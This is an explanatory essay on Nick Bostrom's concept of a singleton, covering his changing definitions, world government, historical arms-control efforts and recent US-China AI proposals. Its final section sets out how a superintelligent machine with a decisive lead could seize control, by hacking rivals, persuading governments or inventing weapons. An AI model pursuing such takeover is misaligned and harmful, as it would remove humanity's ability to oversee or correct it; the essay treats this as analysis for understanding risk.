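# Bostrom's singleton, and whether a single governing agency would need a common language or common institutions

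## What Bostrom means by a singleton

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into discussions of humanity's long-term future in the late 1990s. A world government or a machine far more intelligent than any person could be a singleton. On Bostrom's account, a population whose members all hold the same values could also be one, even without a government. The opposite is a multipolar world, which has several independent powers at the highest level, such as today's world of sovereign states.

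Bostrom groups such different things under one name because each could solve coordination problems on a global scale. In a coordination problem, parties do worse than they could because their choices do not fit together. In an arms race, for example, every state buys weapons because its neighbours do, and all end up poorer and no safer. In *What is a Singleton?*, a short note that a philosophy journal printed in 2006, Bostrom (2005) argued that some of these problems may have no solution while many independent agencies share the top level, and that a species able to solve them may in the long run develop very differently from one that is not. Bostrom defined the term several times between 1998 and 2014, and the definitions differ in ways that affect what a singleton must contain.

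### The definition from 1998 to 2014

In an early definition, from a September 1998 mailing-list message titled *List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) described a singleton as a power that faces no external competition and is constrained only by physical nature and the standards it sets for itself. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, who had associated him with the idea of a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom thought the phrase could mislead, because a singleton could choose to have as much competition within itself as it liked, however fierce.

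That definition covers a singleton's relation to outsiders but almost nothing about its internal makeup. By November Bostrom was trying to fill that gap. In a message headed *Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was "still looking for a really good definition" and offered some remarks on the concept. A singleton could have one mind or contain a great many independent ones, including human minds. The concept had more to do with global efficiency than with unity of mind. His illustration was a paper by the economist Robin Hanson about a Darwinian race to colonise space, in which the competitors burn up resources that all of them could have used. Such a race would be wasteful for the world as a whole, so it could not happen under a singleton. Bostrom deliberately left open what the efficiency was for. A singleton could adopt any of a large number of global goals, such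 as letting humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

A week later another contributor, Peter McCluskey, proposed a plainer name for what Bostrom had described, "noncoercive world government" (McCluskey 1998). He wrote that if the words sounded odd together, this probably reflected how hard it would be to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires. He was presumably worried that somebody has to stop people who coerce others, and that stopping people is a large part of what governments do.

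Bostrom (1998) answered the same day that freedom from coercion does not mean having all one's desires satisfied. He seems to have thought McCluskey meant the inhabitants' desires, when McCluskey more likely meant Bostrom's own list of requirements, but his example is still relevant. Suppose that people exist as uploads, which are minds transferred from biological brains to computers. A singleton could then make it physically impossible for uploads to harm or steal from one another, so nobody would have to order anyone to stop stealing. It could also make it impossible for any group to use force to keep other groups from joining special communities.

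McCluskey could have replied that whoever arranges the world in this way still governs it by coercion, which is now built into the world's design. That seems right about who decides. But the example shows that order can be kept without issuing commands, though the two usually go together. If the surroundings make a forbidden act impossible, the inhabitants need not understand a command, or even know that anyone has issued one. Bostrom did not draw this conclusion in 1998, though it bears directly on whether a singleton needs a language.

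Bostrom's next version came from an argument about evolution in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on how humanity might die out or squander its future. He imagined a world of uploads and machine intelligences that can copy themselves almost instantly. Some spend part of their resources on "hobbies", activities that people may value but that bring in nothing. Those without hobbies grow faster and eventually crowd out the rest. A society that wanted to keep its hobbyists could tax everybody else for their benefit, but that works only until it meets a society without such a tax, which wastes nothing and will eventually outcompete it. Bostrom concluded that the policy may therefore succeed only if there is just one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. He called this kind of organisation a singleton, and added that it need not be a monolith and could contain a highly diverse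 ecology of groups and individuals.

This argument explains why it matters so much to Bostrom that there is only one independent agent. The hobbyists need a world in which nobody outside the arrangement is free to undercut it, and one independent holdout with room to grow is enough to prevent that. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom's fuller treatment of the same scenario, replaces the 2002 paper's one independent agent with one independent decision-making power. This small change perhaps loosens the idea a little, since many people can share a power more easily than they can make up an agent.

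The 2005 note keeps the count of one and adds a description of what the one can do. Bostrom lists two abilities among a singleton's powers:

- it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy;
- it can exert effective control over major features of its domain, and he gives taxation and the allocation of territory as examples.

Any candidate for a singleton must have both of these powers. In 1998 Bostrom used the word for the agency itself, but his 2005 definition applies it to the whole world order in which such an agency exists. He still calls a machine "a singleton" a few lines later, and the difference seems to matter little.

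By the time of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had shifted the emphasis of his definition to coordination. He describes a singleton as some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems, whether or not it resembles any familiar form of human government. His examples include a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, a strong set of global norms with effective provisions for their own enforcement, and an alien overlord.

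### Counting agencies and testing what they can do

Under Bostrom's 2002 and 2004 definitions, a singleton exists if there is only one independent agency at the top level. His 2014 definition depends instead on whether the agency can solve major global coordination problems. Two hypothetical cases show how much the results can differ.

A world federation could have a constitution, a parliament and no rival, yet have provinces that ignore its laws on arms control. It would be a singleton on a simple count of supreme authorities, but not by function, because the arms race would continue. A defender of the structural definition could reply that provinces able to ignore the centre are independent agencies, so the count was wrong. That reply is fair, but it makes the structural definition depend heavily on function, because the only way to find out whether a province is independent is then to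 see what the centre can make it do.

Suppose two hundred sovereign states, with no authority above them, had treaties that reliably solved every major global problem. Structurally, this world would have two hundred agencies and no singleton, but the treaty system would qualify by function if it could be called an agency. In 2014 Bostrom counted self-enforcing global norms as a possible singleton, which suggests he would call it one, at least if the treaties also enforced themselves.

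The functional definition therefore includes candidates without a government, which fit the structural definition only with some stretching. But "major" is vague, and a world might handle its arms races and still fail to prevent a wasteful race into space. "Singleton" could also come to mean only a world in which things go well. Two features of Bostrom's account guard against this. First, he speaks of an ability to solve the problems, so a singleton that could stop its inhabitants from fighting but prefers to let them fight is still a singleton. Second, he requires an agency, though in a broad sense. In the 2005 note, he says that one candidate must produce effectively coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society, which is more than the absence of trouble.

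The same note contains both kinds of definition. It opens by defining a singleton as a single agency at the highest level, and about a page later Bostrom says that the one essential property all possible singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems. The Effective Altruism Forum's later entry on the term, created by the user Pablo, uses a functional definition in which humanity would form a singleton if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, in *Singleton*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, include the two powers in their definition. They add that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might wipe one out on coming to power, so a machine alone on an empty planet would qualify. An essay on existential risk, *Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments*, uses the word as another name for a single world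 government. This is the narrowest of these usages, and Bostrom rules it out because he considers a world government in the ordinary sense to be one type of singleton among many.

### The examples of 2005

The range of the concept is clearest from the examples that Bostrom gives in the note:

- a democratic world republic, or a world dictatorship;
- a friendly superintelligent machine (a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest), so long as nothing else is powerful enough to threaten its existence or thwart its plans;
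- a "transcending upload", which is a human mind that has moved to a computer, grown superintelligent there and come to dominate the world;
- a convergence of values, in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals, so that the values and the people who hold them together make up the agency;
- a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself, because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders and the outsiders find that it pays to join.

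Bostrom had considered convergence before the 2005 note. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, an essay he first wrote in 1997, he discussed whether all sufficiently advanced cultures might arrive at the same policy on colonising space, which would help explain why nobody on Earth has seen signs of aliens. He was writing about civilisations that had developed separately, and he did not describe them as a single agency. He took that step in the 2005 note, in two sentences and without much argument.

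Several of Bostrom's remarks in the note seem meant to keep readers from picturing a singleton as an enormous ministry. A singleton can contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide what it does. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton could be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. Bostrom had told McCluskey something similar about the uploads seven years earlier. He also warns against assuming that every singleton would share the rigidity, inefficiency and micromanagement of some large human bureaucracies.

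Bostrom is strict about what "the highest level" means. A world government on Earth would not count if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach of Earth. The universe could contain many singletons, however, if they were too far apart to affect one another. Whether something is a singleton thus depends on its surroundings as well as its own constitution. A government that ruled all of humanity could lose the status if a colony on Mars became independent, even if the government's own laws stayed the same. This follows from the worry about holdouts in the 2002 paper, since a colony able to undercut Earth's policies could do so just as effectively from another planet.

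### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom also predicts that a singleton will form, but he has softened this prediction over the years. In September 1998 he used the name "singleton thesis" for the claim that a permanent singleton will form in the non-distant future. In *Existential Risks* he treated it as an open question whether one will form at all. His 2005 version, the singleton hypothesis, is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He no longer claims that this will happen soon or that the singleton will be permanent, only that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. He still considers the question open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not.

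He attaches no number to that judgement. His reasons include the long historical growth of political units and the chance that one party gains a decisive technological lead. The scope of the judgement depends heavily on how broadly a singleton is defined. A reader who thinks a world state very unlikely can still accept the hypothesis, because a singleton might instead take the form of a machine, a moral code or a convergence of values. For the same reason, showing that no government could ever run the whole world would not refute it. The hypothesis is easier to believe the more kinds of thing count as a singleton, which is some reason to examine closely whether the stranger kinds should count.

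### Language, code and institution

Familiar governments depend on language and staffed offices to publish laws, hear complaints and send out tax demands. A world government would therefore seem to need a common language and common institutions, and perhaps any singleton would too. Examining that idea requires distinguishing three things that people often confuse, all of which are present at an ordinary road junction with traffic lights.

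Traffic lights are a code, a fixed set of signals with agreed meanings. There are only a few signals, and drivers cannot combine them to say anything new. A police officer can tell a driver "the bridge is down, go round by the mill", even if the driver has never heard that sentence before, because they share a language, an open-ended system in which people can compose and understand new messages. An institution backs both the lights and the officer. It is a standing set of rules and roles with some means of enforcing them, and it includes the authority that decides where lights go, the office that issues licences and the court that fines drivers for ignoring a red light.

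A common language, a common code and common institutions don't always occur together. A visitor who doesn't know a word of the local language can drive safely through a town by following the traffic lights alone, and two strangers who share a language can talk for hours without any institution overseeing them. The lights keep directing traffic at four in the morning, when there is no officer within miles, although somebody had to install them and drivers have learnt to expect a fine. A code may therefore be enough to run an arrangement, even if setting it up took much more.

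Bostrom does not discuss whether a singleton would need a common language or common institutions. The word "language" does not appear in his note. He lists communication technologies, along with surveillance, mind control and artificial intelligence, among the technologies that might facilitate the creation of a singleton, but he does not say they are necessary. He requires little more in the way of organisation. He says that some types of singleton would have the disadvantage of extra layers of bureaucracy, which implies that others would not. He also expects the spread of cryptography to make it harder to form singletons that rely on strong centralised control, so presumably he thinks others could manage without such control.

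Bostrom never asks whether a singleton would need a common language or common institutions, so any answer has to come from his examples and from other people's findings about coordination.

### Two governmental powers and some ungoverned examples

Some of Bostrom's examples are hard to reconcile with the two powers. Taxation normally involves assessors, collectors, a treasury and penalties for people who refuse to pay. Allocating territory requires surveyors, registers and a court to settle boundary disputes. A world republic or a dictatorship would have all of these, and a superintelligent machine might do the whole job by itself. But a moral code has no treasury, and shared values do not by themselves give a population a land registry. If a singleton must be able to tax, it is not obvious that these two qualify, yet Bostrom says that each could constitute a singleton.

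One way out is to read the list of powers loosely, but this would leave the concept with very few limits. Bostrom introduces the list with the words "Among its powers would be", and gives taxation and territory in brackets as examples of what a singleton controls. On this reading, the powers are typical of a singleton, but some singletons might lack them. People who agree about what is good but cannot protect their agreement from the first ambitious dissenter would then count as a singleton, even though they could not prevent the arms races and colonisation races that led Bostrom to introduce the idea.

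It seems better to treat the powers as requirements and read the examples generously. A singleton needs control over the division of resources and land, by whatever means. A moral code could oblige its followers to give a tenth of what they produce to common purposes and to shun anyone who refused. This would serve the purpose of a tax without needing an agency to collect it. The code would also have to be definite enough for two followers who want the same valley to agree on who should have it. Bostrom recognizes this and requires the code to be sufficiently prescriptive. He doesn't require anything similar of the convergence of values, which is odd, because people can agree completely about what is worth having and still disagree about who gets it or who goes first.

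For each form of singleton, then, we need to find out what its parts must share, what they can do without, and whether the result really has the two powers. We need to check the powers because it is easy to describe a world that gets by without a common language if nothing in that world ever has to be enforced or divided up. Anything that only makes coordination quicker or easier counts as a help, as communication technology does for Bostrom, and not as something the parts must share.

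## A world government, elected or dictatorial

A world state is the form of singleton that most clearly has institutions. It is less clear whether it would also need a common language. Large governments have often ruled subjects who had no common language, but their senior officials have usually shared one.

### Where government depends on language

A world government would need language to tax land, but not always a common language. The tax rule would have to cover awkward cases, such as a farmer who sells a field to his brother and rents it back, which a set of signals like traffic lights could not express. The people drafting it would argue over single words, so they would need to share a language or have very good interpreters. The government could then tell landowners what they owe in any language they understand. A surveyor from abroad could measure a field without speaking to anyone,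 but would have to ask who owns it. If the owner didn't pay, bailiffs could seize a cow without speaking, but if he said he had already paid, a court would have to hear him.

A government therefore needs language most for making rules and settling disputes, and least for measuring and seizing things. Not everybody needs to speak the same language, as long as each official can talk to the next and the last official can talk to the farmer. The Persian kings of the fifth century BC ruled from Egypt to the edge of India in roughly this way. Their scribes wrote to one another in Aramaic, while most of their subjects kept speaking their own languages.

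Such a chain suits a dictatorship, which has to send orders down and get reports back. Citizens of a world republic would also have to judge candidates and argue with one another. John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a mixture of languages makes this next to impossible, because groups that each follow their own newspapers and leaders cannot form the united public opinion that representative government needs. Switzerland was already a counterexample when he wrote, and India has been a much larger one since its first general election in 1951–52. Mill was probably right that the groups follow different debates, and a world electorate might well vote in blocs. That is a reason to expect a world republic to work badly, but it does not show that one could not exist.

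Voters could also give up the republic. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on how the first project to build human-level AI might become a world government, cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join such a project, the figure was 31%. The note uses these numbers to argue that a coalition of democracies would be safer than a democracy of the whole world. It also recommends giving each country a fixed, weighted vote. With one vote per person, a country could seize power by multiplying its population, especially once digital people can vote. If each country had one vote instead, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times the voting power per person of the United States. The note acknowledges that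 after enough uneven growth, fixed weights would no longer represent anybody fairly.

### Many languages in one state, one language in two

The European Union governs some 450 million citizens without a common language. It makes law in 24 official languages, and every version has equal legal force. When two versions differ in meaning, the Court of Justice compares them and considers the law's purpose. The Court's roughly two dozen judges, however, use French as their common language when they deliberate in private, without interpreters.

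The European Union is weak evidence about world government because it enforces so little itself. It has no army, national customs officers collect its duties, and Britain was able to leave in 2020. India is a better test. It taxes, polices and defends more than 1.4 billion people, and its constitution lists 22 languages. The central government works mainly in Hindi and English. The constitution's drafters meant to phase out English for most official purposes after fifteen years. When the deadline arrived in 1965, people in the Tamil-speaking south rioted against the prospect of Hindi alone, and parliament kept English. Trying to move to one official language arguably endangered India's unity more than using two had.

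A common language does not guarantee a common government. Koreans share a language, but in 1948 they formed two rival states, which were at war two years later. Nearly all Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda, yet in 1994 extremists there organised the killing of at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. A radio station broadcasting in Kinyarwanda urged the killers on. A shared language makes coordination easier, which helps people who want to destroy a political order as much as those who want to run it.

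Four hand-picked cases cannot show what usually happens, but *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, by James Fearon and David Laitin (2003), covers 161 countries and 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. Fearon and Laitin estimated the odds that a war would start in each country each year, given the country's income, population, terrain, political stability and diversity. One of their measures of diversity was the chance that two people picked at random would belong to different ethnolinguistic groups. Once they took account of income, more diverse countries were no more likely to fall into civil war. However, $1,000 less in income per head went with about 41% higher odds of a war starting in a given year. They attributed this to poor states' weak police and bad roads, which help guerrillas.

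This measure counts the groups in a country but doesn't show which of them hold power. Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, found that groups shut out of central government were more likely to rebel, particularly if they had recently lost power. Nils-Christian Bormann, Cederman and Manuel Vogt (2017), in *Language, Religion, and Ethnic Civil War*, compared each group with the one that dominated its state. They found that conflict was more likely where the two differed in language than where they differed in religion. One plausible reason is that a state can do without an official religion but has to write its forms in some language, and the choice affects who gets government jobs.

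So a world state could probably govern people who speak thousands of languages, but it would be unwise to treat its choice of working languages as a technical detail. These studies all concern states with neighbours, which may arm rebels or give the population a reason to stick together. A world state would have none, and it is unclear whether that would make rebellion rarer.

### Why France taught its citizens French

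If states can govern in many languages, it is odd that so many have imposed one. France is the usual example. A royal ordinance of 1539 required French in legal documents, which mainly affected people who drew up or paid for them. Kings taxed Breton and Occitan speakers for another 250 years without much caring what they spoke at home. The revolutionaries of 1789 cared more because they wanted citizens to understand the laws, and at first they ordered translations. In 1794 the priest and politician Henri Grégoire told the National Convention that at least six million people knew no French and about as many could not hold a sustained conversation in it. He proposed to wipe out the dialects. Compulsory schooling achieved much of this, but only a century later.

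The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that states adopt such policies for the convenience of their officials. An inspector who doesn't know the local language, or the local system of weights, has to rely on local people who may have reasons to mislead him. Scott thought that an official language might be the most powerful simplification states impose, because so many others depend on it.

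Machine translation weakens this motive. Meta reported in November 2025 that its Omnilingual ASR system could transcribe speech in more than 1,600 languages, and that for 78% of them it got fewer than one character in ten wrong. This is the company's own measurement, and transcription is only the first step towards translation. One wrong character in ten would also be a serious problem in a land register, and the system still doesn't cover several thousand smaller languages. Even so, an inspector now depends much less on the village notable who speaks both languages, and a world state founded in this century would have less reason than France had to send a schoolteacher everywhere.

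The French revolutionaries also wanted a common language to secure loyalty. In January 1794 Bertrand Barère, who feared what Bretons were hearing from their priests, told the Convention that federalism and superstition spoke Breton. Translation software does not help a government make its subjects loyal. It might make a dictator more tolerant of minority languages, since he could monitor conversations in all of them, though that surveillance would be bad for their speakers. A government that relies on translation also needs an office with the authority to decide which version counts in court when, for example, two translations of a tax law differ. Better translation therefore reduces the need for a common language but leaves the need for common institutions largely unchanged.

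### Latin, tithes and crossbows

The medieval Catholic Church had both a common language and common institutions. Clergy from Iceland to Sicily wrote to one another in Latin. The Church had its own law and courts, and it claimed a tenth of what people produced, though much of the tithe stayed with local clergy or went to local lords. It might look like a singleton to someone who knew only that Bostrom's singleton can tax.

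The medieval Church lacked the supremacy a singleton needs. In 1139 a Church council forbade Christians to use crossbows against other Christians, one of the earliest attempts at arms control on a continental scale, but princes went on hiring crossbowmen. In 1296 Pope Boniface VIII forbade clergy to pay taxes to kings without papal consent. King Philip IV of France responded by stopping money from leaving his kingdom, and the pope gave way the following year. The Church could tax only as long as kings let the money through. When the two men quarrelled again in 1303, Philip's men seized the pope in his own palace, and the Church could not protect him.

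An international authority might be useful even if it dealt only with a few extreme dangers, such as laboratories that breed new diseases, and left its members free to quarrel about everything else. It could work if inspectors saw what was happening in every country and enough members would join in punishing an offender. Countries have, after all, fought wars without using every weapon they had. Such an authority might reduce the risk of catastrophe with much smaller political sacrifices than a world state would require. But it would last only while its strongest members tolerated it, so it would not be a singleton.

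A familiar objection to world government is that, even with an army, it would inherit the troubles of existing governments. Abolishing states would turn wars between them into civil wars and struggles between factions, and a government ruling everybody would have more potential secessionists than any before it. Existing governments also mishandle quite predictable disasters, such as earthquakes along known faults. Defenders reply that parties inside a state usually fight less destructively than states do, and that some problems are hard mainly because no government has authority over the whole problem. Ocean fisheries, for example, have often fared worse than national forests. The comparison is not entirely fair, since a government can divide a forest into plots and hold one company responsible for each, which is harder to do with fish because they move from place to place.

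This objection is strongest against people who expect any world state to bring peace. It is weaker against Bostrom, because a world government that secessionists could break up would not be a singleton in his sense. But this means that founding a world government would not be enough to create a singleton. The government would also have to be able to hold together, and it might take a civil war to find out whether it could.

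### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under a single world authority. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the authority would have controlled every atomic activity dangerous to world security and licensed the others. The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American government study from earlier that year. According to the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan*, the report's proposal would have made the authority the sole owner of the technology.

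Baruch's main addition concerned punishment. Evatt, in *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australia's foreign minister to his government, set out the offences for which Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating atomic material suitable for a bomb;
- seizing a plant that belonged to the authority or held its licence;
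- wilfully interfering with the authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto enforcement action. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use this veto to escape punishment for these offences. Time's *International faces to the sun* reported warm applause for the speech, followed by private grumbling among delegates that the veto clause was unrealistic.

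The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal within days. According to a telegram by Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Only the United States had any at the time. Baruch wanted inspection and control in place before his country gave up its bombs, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory in exchange for a promise to disarm later. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs first and hope that inspection followed.

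On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing the veto ban by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko repeated his objection to the ban in English. He and the Americans understood each other, but they disagreed about who would be able to punish whom, and the Soviet Union expected to lose most votes on that question. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or even desirable. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that the negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The United Nations dissolved the commission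 in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe reviewed these years in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) and drew the encouraging lesson that radical schemes for control can win broad support. They added that the support may be shallow or cynical. This seems true of a vote in which the country whose agreement was most needed abstained.

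The plan probably would not have created a singleton at first, even if the Soviet Union had accepted it. The authority would have owned mines and reactors but had no army. If a great power had seized the plants on its own soil, which was one of the listed offences, other great powers would have had to punish it, and that would have meant war. Removing the veto would have made that war lawful but no easier to win. The authority would also have controlled only atomic energy. It would have had no general power to tax or to allocate territory, and states could have gone on racing to build tanks and bombers. Its powers might have grown, because an agency that can enter any factory to look for uranium already has much of what it needs to search for anything else.

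The plan also shows that some enforcement needs little shared language. Instruments can detect separated uranium in any country, and "no bomb material outside licensed plants" is nearly simple enough to be a code. The fifth offence is different because deciding whether a new project is dangerous takes experts, arguments and someone to make the final decision.

### Plan A and the American and Chinese governments

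A recent proposal for superintelligence resembles Baruch's in its ambition. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends Plan A, under which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who did some of the writing, explains how two governments that distrust each other could keep such a deal. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The forecasters estimate that the search would find 98.5% of chips, and calculate that a government that cheated would need more than a decade to build a decisive lead with the rest.

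Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a plan enforced by threat, in which cryptographic software would let either China or the United States halt the AI chips at any time. The plan's name for this balance is mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine that neither side will strike first if both would be ruined. Other countries would get data centres and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, but hardly any say in them.

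Each of the two governments could therefore bring the arrangement down, which leaves two independent agencies at the top. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also criticised the plan for giving a lot of detail about how each side could destroy the other's computing power and almost none about how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. In the scenario, a training method is forbidden if a majority of nations consider it unsafe, with each nation's view weighted by its bargaining clout. The post objected that this rule only describes the balance of power that existed before the deal, whereas treaties are supposed to narrow what the parties can fight about. Nuclear deterrence also relies on radar that shows plainly whether missiles are in the air, but the warning that an AI is getting out of control might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

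One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thought that even open research plus the mutual threat, with governments muddling through case by case, would greatly improve on the present. He may be right, but the arrangement still isn't a single agency, because Bostrom requires coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour, and muddling through under threat fits that poorly. The critic doubted that the missing procedure was an oversight, since any tiebreaker that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. Baruch's veto clause had the same problem.

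The deal would also be fragile. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties on nuclear arms lasted some decades, but the last one expired in 2026. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if Plan A broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried it. This is a serious drawback for people who think the ordinary risk is modest. And China might never sign. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that its leaders could understand the dangers perfectly and still prefer weaker AI under their own control.

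Plan A would control one major feature of its world, since almost all advanced computing would run under its rules. It would come closer to being a singleton at the very end, when the two governments give AI systems they have come to trust the final say over matters such as nuclear launches. Until then, it would be a truce verified by inspections, and both governments would have to keep agreeing to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter alternative, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development can go ahead safely. That plan would also depend on the two countries continuing to agree.

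The United States and China have agreed to something far more modest, and they did so without using the same name for its subject. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, calls the same arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

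Differences in wording matter more once there is an agreement to enforce. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the version from China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An inspector could not tell from these two accounts whether an automated missile battery would break the agreement. The inspector would need a text that both sides had accepted and someone entitled to interpret it, which even perfect translation would not provide. Neither seems close, as Trump has said he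 opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Does the trend end at one?

Bostrom thinks history points towards a singleton because, over the long run, people have organised themselves at higher and higher levels, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's multinational organisations and regional alliances. If this trend continued, it would lead to a single agency. In 1978, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had several hundred thousand independent political units around 1000 BC. He projected their decline forward and predicted a world state in about 2300.

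The early part of this record is hard to dispute, even if the counts are rough, but the recent part looks different. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up. Bostrom's list also shifts from bands and nation states, which take their own final decisions, to regional alliances, which usually do not, since their members can ignore them or leave. If only supreme authorities count, the series has not moved beyond the state. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he suggests that another catastrophe could lead governments to integrate further, but states kept final authority after both wars.

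There is also reason to expect this trend to stall before it reaches a single government. States grew largely by conquering their neighbours or by joining together against them. The last few great powers would have no outside enemy to unite against, and nuclear weapons have made conquest among them close to suicidal. Several large blocs watching one another could be a stable end point. Bostrom's other argument, that one party might gain a decisive technological lead, doesn't depend on the trend and seems stronger.

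In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt tried to explain what would drive states toward a world government. He argued that people and groups fight to be recognised as equals, and that any order which denies some of them recognition is unstable. As weapons become more destructive, the fighting does more harm. In his account, these pressures move states step by step from a bare balance of power, through shared rules and collective security, to a world state, which he defined as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He thought the process could stop only there, because no other order secures recognition for everyone.

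Wendt thought a world state could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, and that national armies might survive as its contractors, provided it could command a binding response to threats. So it would need a common institution for deciding when to use force, but not a common language.

Vaughn Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected to the word "inevitable". Wendt had made his name by arguing that states are not condemned to rivalry, because their behavior depends on how they have come to see one another. Shannon pointed out that if this is true, they are not condemned to unite either. Leaders can refuse recognition for a very long time, or grant enough of it to keep the peace without giving up sovereignty. This seems right, and the last eighty years fit Shannon's argument better than Wendt's. Most former colonies sought recognition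 by founding their own states, and once they had seats at the United Nations, few showed any wish to merge.

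## A single superintelligent machine

Wendt's world state depends on governments agreeing to it, or at least ceasing to resist it. A single machine could make their agreement irrelevant if nobody could stop it. In the 2005 note, Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence could use that lead to keep others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its own security. He developed the idea at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage in technology or other means large enough to allow complete world domination.

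### How a lead could become a singleton

Bostrom's argument starts with several projects racing to build a machine about as capable as a person. One succeeds first, perhaps by a few months. Until then, human researchers have done most of the work of improving the machine. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the machine contributes more to its own improvement than they do, and each gain makes it better at finding the next.

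He describes the speed of this process with a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. Suppose the machine does all the research, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If every gain is as hard as the last, its intelligence doubles at regular intervals, like money at compound interest. If gains get harder in proportion to its intelligence, the two effects cancel out and its intelligence rises by the same amount in each period. Progress speeds up only if the difficulty rises more slowly than the machine's intelligence.

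Bostrom looked at earlier technology races and found that the leader was typically ahead by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, while the Americans launched a satellite less than four months after Sputnik. Whether such a lead matters depends on how long a machine takes to get from human level to superintelligence. The leader will probably finish before anyone else has started if the transition takes days, but rivals will have plenty of time to copy, buy or steal its work if it takes decades. Bostrom thought that rivals might or might not catch up if the transition took months or years, and he expected it to be explosive if it happened at all.

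Finally, the leader has to use its advantage. A superintelligence might break into its rivals' computers, persuade their governments to stop, or invent weapons they couldn't defend against. Once no other project could catch up and no army could threaten it, there would be a single agency at the highest level. Bostrom did not claim that any of these steps was certain, and the chance that all of them happen is lower than the chance of any one.

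### Why a machine might use a lead that people would not

The United States did not take over the world while it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bostrom asked what might hold back a human organisation in such a position, and he argued that the same considerations would restrain a machine less:

- Few people would stake everything they own on a coin toss for twice as much, and governments are cautious in a similar way. A machine might value every extra unit of resources as much as the last, in which case it would take the bet at slightly better than even odds.
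- People follow rules and habits that exclude some profitable acts, whereas a machine might simply choose whatever best served its goal.
- Leaders are often unsure how strong they are. A superintelligence could probably judge its own position better.
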